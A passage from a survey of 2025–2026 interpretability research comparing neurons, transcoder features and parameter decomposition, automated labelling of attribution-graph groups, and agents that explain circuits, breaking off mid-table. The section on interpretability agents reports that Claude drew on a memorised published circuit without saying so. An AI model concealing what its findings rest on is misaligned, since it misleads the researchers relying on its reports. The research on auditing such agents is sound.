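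The 7.8% figure also leaves out the shared expert, which Goodfire didn't ablate. With that expert counted, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. No one has yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

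testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a broader objection, that how easy a model is to interpret depends on the prompts one studies. People want to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and good results on ordinary text may not carry over to those.

Other new evidence favours neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So even if single neurons are readable, recalling a fact usually involves a group of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers found that neurons steered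 models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Splitting up the weights

Neurons and features describe activations, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the weights that compute them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) sought pieces that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any input. Their first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, took too much computing power, partly because each piece needed as much memory as the whole model, and was too sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) acknowledged both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, where they replaced the method.

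The stochastic version and its 2026 successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), use much smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece $c$, called a subcomponent, reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

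A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, and trains the model's output to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training also pushes the importances towards 0.

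Allowing any combination of the unimportant pieces to be removed is a much stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed both would count them as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 2, so the stricter test counts both as important. The 2025 version sampled masks at random, while VPD also searches for the masks that do the most damage.

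The same rule discourages the splitting that affects transcoders. If the method divided one mechanism into many near-copies and marked only one as important on each token, the masks could also turn on the others, and their combined output would be too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. That is a large loss, although VPD replaced 24 weight matrices at once, while the GPT-4 measurement replaced a single layer. A more serious problem is that the decomposition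 withstood about 20 steps of searching for damaging masks but broke down completely at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't necessarily desirable, but nobody has established how much is enough.

At first, VPD also appeared to clearly beat transcoders, predicting better with the same number of active parts. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds of method on the same objectives, though VPD was more robust when the test differed from the training.

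VPD's most distinctive result is that one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix produce previous-token behaviour in several attention heads at once. One of the model's heads looks like a standard previous-token head, but an explanation based on that head alone would miss the pieces' role in the other heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had little effect.

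When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers said the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about, but the published evidence so far comes from a model about one hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to have less tangled circuits instead of untangling them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

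They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. At any given level of performance, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges (individual nonzero weights) as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

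The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. This explanation covers every weight in the circuit, which no explanation of a feature circuit has done.

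Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to fail to detect the nesting. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a strong test because the error was predicted from the circuit and nobody had designed it into the task.

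Even these models have circuits that are hard to isolate. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts omitted from the short explanation add another 1,217. Researchers explained three circuits, each of which took one researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

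The main drawback of training models with sparse weights is that it makes them less capable. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model improves this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce or fully explain a leading model.

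Researchers tried to connect sparse and ordinary models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

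### The same behaviour in different parts

The best comparison between kinds of parts uses a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer through transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues later traced it through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found a circuit of 257 neurons. The 23 they picked out for their especially meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups as the features, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group, except the one representing the word "state", also changed the top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

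So the main steps stayed the same when both the model and the parts changed. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and the explanation leaves out 234 of the neurons.

The finer details of an explanation depended on the parts used. In VPD's small model, analyzing attention heads identifies one previous-token head, while analyzing weights identifies a mechanism shared among several heads. Earlier, on the Greater-Than task, Goodfire's transcoder features had given a messier account than the neurons people had found by hand. The choice of parts seems to matter more for claims about what each part does than for a rough account of the steps.

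None of these studies tests all three approaches in the same way on one model. A fair test would explain one behaviour in terms of each kind of part, at similar length, and compare how well the explanations predict the effects of new interventions and the model's behaviour on unusual inputs, as the bracket circuit predicted the error on long lists. Neurons would gain support if their descriptions stayed accurate on near misses and a few neurons predicted behaviour as well as the best features did. Features would gain support if they captured concepts that are spread over many neurons, that later parts of the model are shown to use, and that no short list of neurons can replace. Parameter decomposition would gain support if it withstood harder searches for damaging masks and worked in much larger models.

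Models with known mechanisms could help researchers compare neurons, features and weights as the parts of a circuit, and parameter decomposition has already recovered known mechanisms in toy models. But whoever builds such a model decides whether its concepts share neurons, so the result may only reflect that decision. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the difficulty is more basic, because researchers lack a clear account of a neural network's units of computation.

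## Describing groups of features in words, 2025 to 2026

Once software has built and pruned an attribution graph, a person still has to read the features, decide which ones play the same role and name each group. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), this takes one to two hours per graph, so a thousand graphs would take one researcher roughly six months to a year. Earlier attempts to automate the grouping had fallen short. Between October 2025 and August 2026, several teams tried again with other kinds of evidence about what features do and which ones belong together.

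### What drives a feature

*Circuit Insights* (October 2025) still describes one feature at a time, but it uses the feature's connections as evidence. Its simpler method, WeightLens, needs no example texts and no language model to write the description. It uses the transcoder's weights to calculate how strongly each token's starting vector would activate a feature. WeightLens takes the tokens that score more than about four standard deviations above the average and adds tokens from strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model on these candidates and keeps the ones that activate the feature.

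This gave a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and 25.4% in Llama-3.2 (1 billion). Many of the remaining features depend on context, which a list of tokens can't capture.

For those features, a second method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier words reached the feature through attention heads and which of the next 15 tokens the feature affected. It hides the rest of the passage before a language model writes the description. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2 fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, but listing those words would describe it poorly. Its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

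CircuitLens also sorts a feature's activating texts by what made it fire. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of earlier features and heads that contributed on two texts, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two texts with four contributors each have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6, if they share three of their five distinct contributors. The language model describes each cluster of texts separately and then merges the descriptions. In Gemma-2, features had 1.05 clusters on average in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7, so a feature in the middle of the network often fires for several different reasons.

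CircuitLens groups texts, but each description it produces still covers a single feature. These descriptions scored poorly on the one test that checked their effects, because changing a single feature rarely moved the model's output in the direction its description implied. *Circuit Insights* attributes this to redundancy in the model and suggests intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead.

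### Sorting features with test prompts

Probe prompting, which first appeared in November 2025, does put features into groups. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start with the graph for one prompt, such as the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five short test prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers run the model on these prompts and record where each feature fires. Fixed rules then give the feature one of four roles:

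- A **dictionary** feature fires on the same content word every time, such as "Texas".
- A **concept** feature fires on several related words, such as a painter's name and the title of a painting.
- A **relationship** feature fires across much of the prompt without concentrating on any word.
- A **"say X"** feature is in the later half of the network and fires on words like "is" and "the" near a particular content word, which becomes the X.

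Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

The extra prompts help because one prompt can be misleading. A feature in the Dallas graph fires on "is", so it could only be detecting that word. On the test prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital".

With fixed rules, a researcher can see exactly why a feature ended up in a group. The rules are also fairly stable, since moving any of the main thresholds by 10% reassigned at most 1.5% of the features. The four roles are a simplification, though, because standard clustering methods found at least eight types in the same data. The rules also rely on a list of English function words, so they produced incoherent groups on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French words to the list.

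For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. The published human annotation for the same prompt uses just over 20 features in five groups.

### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

Probe prompting infers a feature's role from where it fires. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a system that measures what made a component fire and how the component affected the output. The system works with any method of tracing circuits, but the team traced MLP neurons with RelP, as in their study of neuron circuits from earlier that year. It takes a set of related prompts and works in four stages.

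For each prompt, ADAG adds up the logits of the five most likely next tokens, traces which neurons contributed to that total, and keeps those that contributed more than 0.5% of it.

**Profiling.** Each neuron gets two lists of numbers per prompt. The input attribution measures how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output contribution measures how much the neuron added to the logit of each candidate next token. For token $i$ and candidate $j$, they are

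$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

where $x_i$ is the token's starting vector, $m$ is the neuron's activation and $y_j$ is the candidate's logit. If a neuron's activation is 2 and the gradient of the logit for "Austin" is 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 to "Austin". This includes effects that pass through later layers, which the usual list of promoted tokens leaves out. It also covers candidates that never appear in the text.

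Arora and colleagues have good evidence that descriptions need to include these distant causes and effects. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced the passages that activated them most. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position in the text. An explainer given only the nearby words, or only the next token, will therefore often miss important causes or effects.

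The profiles still leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where a head attends, because RelP holds attention patterns fixed.

**Clustering.** To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $a$, and of their output profiles, $c$. A negative cosine means that two profiles tend to point in opposite directions. ADAG replaces negative values with 0, written $a^+$ and $c^+$, and takes the harmonic mean:

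$$s = \frac{2\,a^+ c^+}{a^+ + c^+}$$

The harmonic mean is high only when both numbers are high. With cosines of 0.9 for inputs and 0.3 for outputs, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.6. If the output cosine is −0.5, the harmonic mean is 0 and the ordinary average is 0.2. This matters because ADAG often finds neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects. If one neuron raises the logit for "Austin" and another lowers it, a group containing both would be hard to describe, and switching the group off might appear to do nothing.

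ADAG averages these scores over the prompts where both neurons appear. A conflict on one prompt can therefore be outweighed by agreement on others. The scores form a matrix $S$, which ADAG divides using spectral clustering. This treats the neurons as a network whose links have the strengths in $S$, and computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the total strength of each neuron's links. To form $k$ groups, it takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each neuron $k$ coordinates. Strongly linked neurons get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm (k-means) then splits them into groups. The researcher has to choose $k$.

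When ADAG sorted neurons into 64 groups on questions about state capitals, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects. Running k-means directly on the profiles produced groups in which 10.3% of pairs did, and the groups varied far more in size. But ADAG's groups aren't clearly separate, scoring only 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

ADAG averages the profiles in each group and has language models describe the group's causes and effects separately. For causes, ADAG gives the model the prompts with the influential words marked. For effects, it gives the model a score from −10 to 10 for each candidate token. As in OpenAI's 2023 method, a simulator then predicts the scores from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description that leads to the predictions most correlated with the real scores. Another model condenses the two descriptions into a short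 label.

The whole process is fast enough to use on large sets of prompts. Tracing 10,000 additions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct took about six hours on four data-centre processors.

### Letting a language model do the sorting

Patel and colleagues asked how much of this machinery is necessary. In August 2026 they described a pipeline that simply gives written descriptions of the features to a language model and asks it to form the groups. They used transcoder features in Gemma-2 and had GPT-5 mini do all the work:

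1. Describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses.
2. Show the model the 50 most influential features and have it create and name groups, leaving out features that seem irrelevant.
3. Show it the remaining features, 50 at a time, to add to the groups.
4. Have it review the result, merge groups that mean the same thing and move misplaced features.

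The model's input also includes the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens. This helps it identify which distinctions matter, but could also lead the model to name a plausible step that the features don't support. Its instructions are to take the names from the feature descriptions and to keep features that represent a concept separate from features that promote the matching word.

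A graph with up to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with 585 costs about 60 cents.

That lets researchers annotate graphs before knowing whether they are interesting. Patel and colleagues did this for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated the results for signs such as hidden intermediate steps and competing answers, and the researchers read ten of the graphs and found two interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and several groups related to rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which they took as a sign of planning. This still needs testing, because the river features might be active only because "North Fork" is usually the name of a river. In the other graph, several Academy Award categories were active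 at once, each promoting a different completion.

They also ran the pipeline on neurons. It grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features, which they took as a sign that many neurons lack a clear concept. But they had kept about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 features, so more of the neurons were probably unimportant. The pipeline grouped similar numbers of each, 32 neurons and 27 features per graph.

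The methods have different blind spots:

| Method | Evidence it uses | Main omissions | How its creators checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | Words, heads and features that drive one feature, and tokens it affects | Does not group features | Description scores, changes to single features |
| Probe prompting | Where features fire on test prompts | Edges of the graph, concepts outside the test prompts | Swapping one entity for another |
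| ADAG | Effects of prompt tokens on a neuron, and of the neuron on candidate tokens | Changes in where heads attend | Simulating the profiles, switching groups off |
| Sorting descriptions | Feature descriptions, the prompt and the likeliest next tokens | Layers, positions and edges of the graph | Detection tests, switching groups off or doubling them |

They label the groups but don't explain in words how the groups work together. The edges between groups are still numbers that a person has to interpret. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, goes further by using agents that follow the edges to answer questions about a prediction.

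### What the description scores measure

ADAG's descriptions compare well with human ones. Arora and colleagues took eight groups that people had identified in the Dallas circuit and had an expert describe them from the same evidence the language models received. The table gives the correlation between the real scores and the simulator's predictions.

| | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, average | 0.779 | 0.774 |
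| Effects, average | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Causes, "say Austin" group | 0.665 | 0.437 |
| Effects, "say Austin" group | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The comparison favours the language models because they produced 20 descriptions of each group and only the highest-scoring one counted. The simulator was also a language model, so it may work better with another model's wording. The result supports using models for this job, but with one expert and eight groups, it is weak evidence that they describe effects better than people do.

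Patel and colleagues tested their groups with two detection tasks, using 15 human-annotated graphs. In the first, a judge model is given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In the second, it is given ten texts and has to pick the five that activate features in the group.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
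|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups' higher scores for finding the feature don't show that these groups are better, because the pipeline groups features with similar descriptions and this test measures whether the descriptions in a group are similar. People may group features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. The wrong options also come from features left out of the groups, and the pipeline leaves out those it classifies as irrelevant. On the texts, human and automatic groups did about equally well.

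The scores' limits are clearer in arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts in Gemma-2 and looked for names that described a mechanism, such as the separate routes Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute the size and the last digit of the answer. Only 12 of 1,885 groups had such a name. About two thirds of the names referred to surface details of the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and most of the rest indicated only that a number was coming.

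On 20 of these graphs, the judge nevertheless found the right feature 87% of the time and the right texts 70% of the time. A group labelled "digit 4" is easy to recognise, so its label can score well without explaining how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent. Gemma-2 might add numbers differently from Haiku, but that wouldn't make the labels more informative.

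The problem probably starts with the feature descriptions, which come from ordinary text. If a description leaves out a feature's role, sorting can't recover it. A feature that helps with addition may also fire on dates and prices, and the pipeline did produce groups with names like "year digits". Lindsey and colleagues had at first mislabelled Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature for the same reason.

### Whether the model uses the groups

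Testing whether the model uses a group requires changing the group's activations. Patel and colleagues did this for 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with another country. Their pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others the feature was in the graph but the pipeline left it out, and in one the pruned graph didn't contain it. Switching off these easily described groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

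In a harder test, Birardi and Paulo took every ordered pair of US states, suppressed one state's groups on the question about that state, and amplified the other state's groups. If the labels are right, the model should then name the other state's capital. They let the model recompute its attention so that the graph's frozen attention patterns couldn't force the result. They also tried questions about book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

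| Questions | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features matched the labelled ones in number and layer. For the labelled groups, the researchers counted the best result for each pair across seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths, so the percentages are higher than a single planned intervention would achieve. Amplifying the state and capital groups at a fixed strength worked for 43.6% of the state pairs. Adding the city groups reduced this to 31.5%, perhaps because their features mostly represent text the model has already processed. The random features also got a search over strengths, along with three attempts, so the search alone can't explain the large gap for states and books. An intervention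 counted as a success if the first piece of the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation, even if the rest was garbled.

People had also annotated the Dallas graph, which allowed a direct comparison. The researchers tried to redirect questions about the other 49 states to Austin, changing only which features they amplified.

| Amplified features | Average number | States redirected |
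|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 4.0 | 38 of 49 |
| Most influential features (best of four sizes) | 100 | 6 of 49 |
| Human groups with labels shuffled | 3.4 | 0 of 49 |

This is the best evidence that the labels identify something the model uses, and not only that the features are influential. Many of the most influential features may help with any question about a capital, so amplifying them wouldn't favour Austin. The human groups needed far fewer features, which suggests that the automatic ones include many that add little. The extra features can matter, though. Amplifying all 67 features sometimes redirected company questions to Mark Zuckerberg, while amplifying up to ten of the most influential never did.

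The failures show which labels were too broad. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect a question about Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" group seems to represent cities in Kansas. Amplifying a group labelled with the company Oculus made the model name the company's product, the Rift, instead of its founder.

ADAG found groups that had readable labels but little effect on the model's answer. On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", and switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7%. But of the 25 groups that Arora and colleagues switched off one at a time, only three changed the probability of "Austin" by more than three percentage points. The other 22 included "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada". Some of these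 groups may matter only in combination, since other parts of the model can make up for one missing group. Still, anyone who read every label as a step in the model's reasoning would be wrong about most of them.

Labels are riskiest when they suggest the wrong effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They traced more than 150 reworded versions of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. On the original prompt, the unchanged model gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 sampled replies. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, the opposite of what those labels suggest.

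Correlations would not have revealed the mistake in the label "medication safety deflection". Across the reworded prompts, harmful advice was less common when that group contributed more, which seems to support the label. The mistake may have arisen because ADAG traced only the first token of the reply. A label can correctly describe how a group affects that token and still mislead an inspector about the advice that follows.

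## Agents that work out what each part of a circuit does, 2026

In the first half of 2026, two teams built agents to explain circuits that had already been located, a task Wang and colleagues had done by hand for the indirect-object circuit. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments, using the results to choose the next ones, so it can test a label further when the label looks doubtful. ADAG, like other pipelines for labelling groups of features, follows fixed steps and can't do this. It describes a group from measurements that its designers chose in advance.

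### An agent tested on published circuits

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, released in March, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. It studies one component at a time and has three main tools. It can see where a head attends, and it can patch a component and measure how the model's output changes. It can also use the logit lens, which lists the tokens that a component directly promotes. The agent works in a loop:

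1. Read the latest results. At the start, these are attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts.
2. Write several hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Design experiments to decide between the hypotheses, with new prompts if necessary.
4. Repeat until one hypothesis seems well supported, then write a short description of the component's role.

The agent used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. For head 9.9, a name mover in the indirect-object circuit, it tried sentences in which people talk or listen instead of giving, and sentences with three people.

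Claude then groups the components that act at the same position in the text by shared role. It does this by comparing written descriptions, without running experiments, as in the pipeline that Patel and colleagues built for features.

The team used the explanations in earlier papers as the answer key:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
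| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Three-letter acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

They measured agreement with the papers in three ways:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of component descriptions that a judge model, GPT-5, matches to the right published role.
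- **Cluster functionality accuracy** does the same for the description of each group. It counts how many of the group's components really have the role that the judge picked, and averages this share over the groups.
- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible match, and reports the share that do.

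The agent scored fairly well, though it didn't consistently match the experts. A much simpler system, which gave the same model a fixed set of results, including patching with ten randomly chosen prompts, and asked for a description in a single pass, did about as well. Letting the model choose its own experiments therefore brought no consistent gain on these measures. The measures may miss some of the benefit because they compare only the final answers. For example, an agent gets no credit for checking its description on new kinds of sentence if the published description never covered them.

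### When the answer key is wrong

Some disagreements came from the papers. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head might do so more reliably on the sentences in the original study, but then the label would describe only its role in that task.

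The box task has a larger problem of this kind. The model is told which object is in each box and must then say what one box contains. The original paper describes 40 heads as fetching the right object. Only 12 of them attended most to the right object on more than half of 500 prompts. For five of them, the token they promoted most was usually one of the wrong objects. A single description of all 40 heads leaves out these differences, and an agent that noticed them would lose marks.

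### When the model already knows the answer

Claude had also memorised part of the published indirect-object circuit. When the team asked it about the circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by number, with a few mistakes elsewhere. During the experiments it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, so someone reading its reports could easily have missed that it already knew part of the answer. For the box task, Claude didn't recognise the circuit but guessed an algorithm close to the published one from a single example. Only a few kinds of behaviour have published circuits, which makes it easier to guess well.

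To find out how much the system relied on its experiments, the team replaced each result with a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

On the indirect-object task, accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels but fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so Claude wasn't simply reciting the paper. At lower noise levels, Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have recognized the pattern despite the noise, since a head that always attends to the right name can still stand out when the shuffled attention falls on different words each time. The drop doesn't rule out memory, because Claude might abandon a remembered answer once the results clearly contradict it.

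A better control changes the network so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) did this with small image classifiers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of a network's weights as text, with no tools. Claude recognised that the network classified images from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of animals and vehicles. It also correctly found weights that separate the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Claude found the separation in its new place but named the classes in their usual order, so its interpretations were wrong. Even when Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10. Most of these results come from single runs, but they show how a model can correctly find structure in the weights and still interpret it from memory.

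Researchers could do something similar with circuits by renumbering the heads within each layer. This wouldn't change what the model computes, but "head 9.9 is a name mover" would refer to the wrong head. The test would catch an agent that had memorized the head numbers, but not one that had memorized only the list of roles.

### Swapping heads that share a role

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They first swap the query and key weights of two heads, which determine where the heads attend, and measure how far the model's predictions move. They then do the same with the value and output weights, which determine what the heads copy. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average of the two effects:

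$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. A standard measure called the silhouette score then compares each head's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

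For example, a head at a distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from another would score 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads, and over repeated runs for the agent and the single pass. It leaves out Greater-Than because the method only handles attention heads.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single pass |
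|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but usually did worse than the experts. Results varied a lot between runs, and each system's best run on the acronym task scored 0.30, well above the experts' groups. Runs with higher scores tended to agree better with the papers, though this relationship was strong for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and very weak for the one in Pythia. The score could therefore help a researcher choose between several runs of an agent.

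The main limitation is that the score doesn't depend on the descriptions. An agent that correctly grouped the name movers but described them as detecting verbs would get the same score. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if they do different things. Heads with the same role in different layers may fail the test because each has learned to use the signals available at its own layer.

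### Circuits compiled from programs

Khan and colleagues avoided published answers by using models whose circuits come from known programs. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights, so researchers know where in the model each step happens.

Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so the transformers in InterpBench, a collection of test models, are newly trained to follow the compiled circuits. Training rewards them for passing the swap tests used in causal abstraction and penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights are much like those of ordinary models.

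In June 2026, Khan and colleagues released AgenticInterpBench, which adds a written role for each component in 84 of these circuits. They left out the two indirect-object models in case agents remembered the answer. The 163 components also have one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 MLP layers |
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | 72 MLP layers |
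| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 MLP layers |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 heads |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 heads |

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), also takes one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** Plan what to measure, write code to record activations or attention patterns, and summarise the results.
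2. **Hypothesise.** Propose what the component does.
3. **Validate.** Design an intervention, predict its result, write and run the code, and decide whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. An ambiguous result usually counts against it.
4. **Revise.** If the hypothesis fails, propose another one that takes the failure into account. After three failures, keep the last hypothesis as a tentative answer.

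HyVE then assigns the tags, writes the final descriptions and works out what task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
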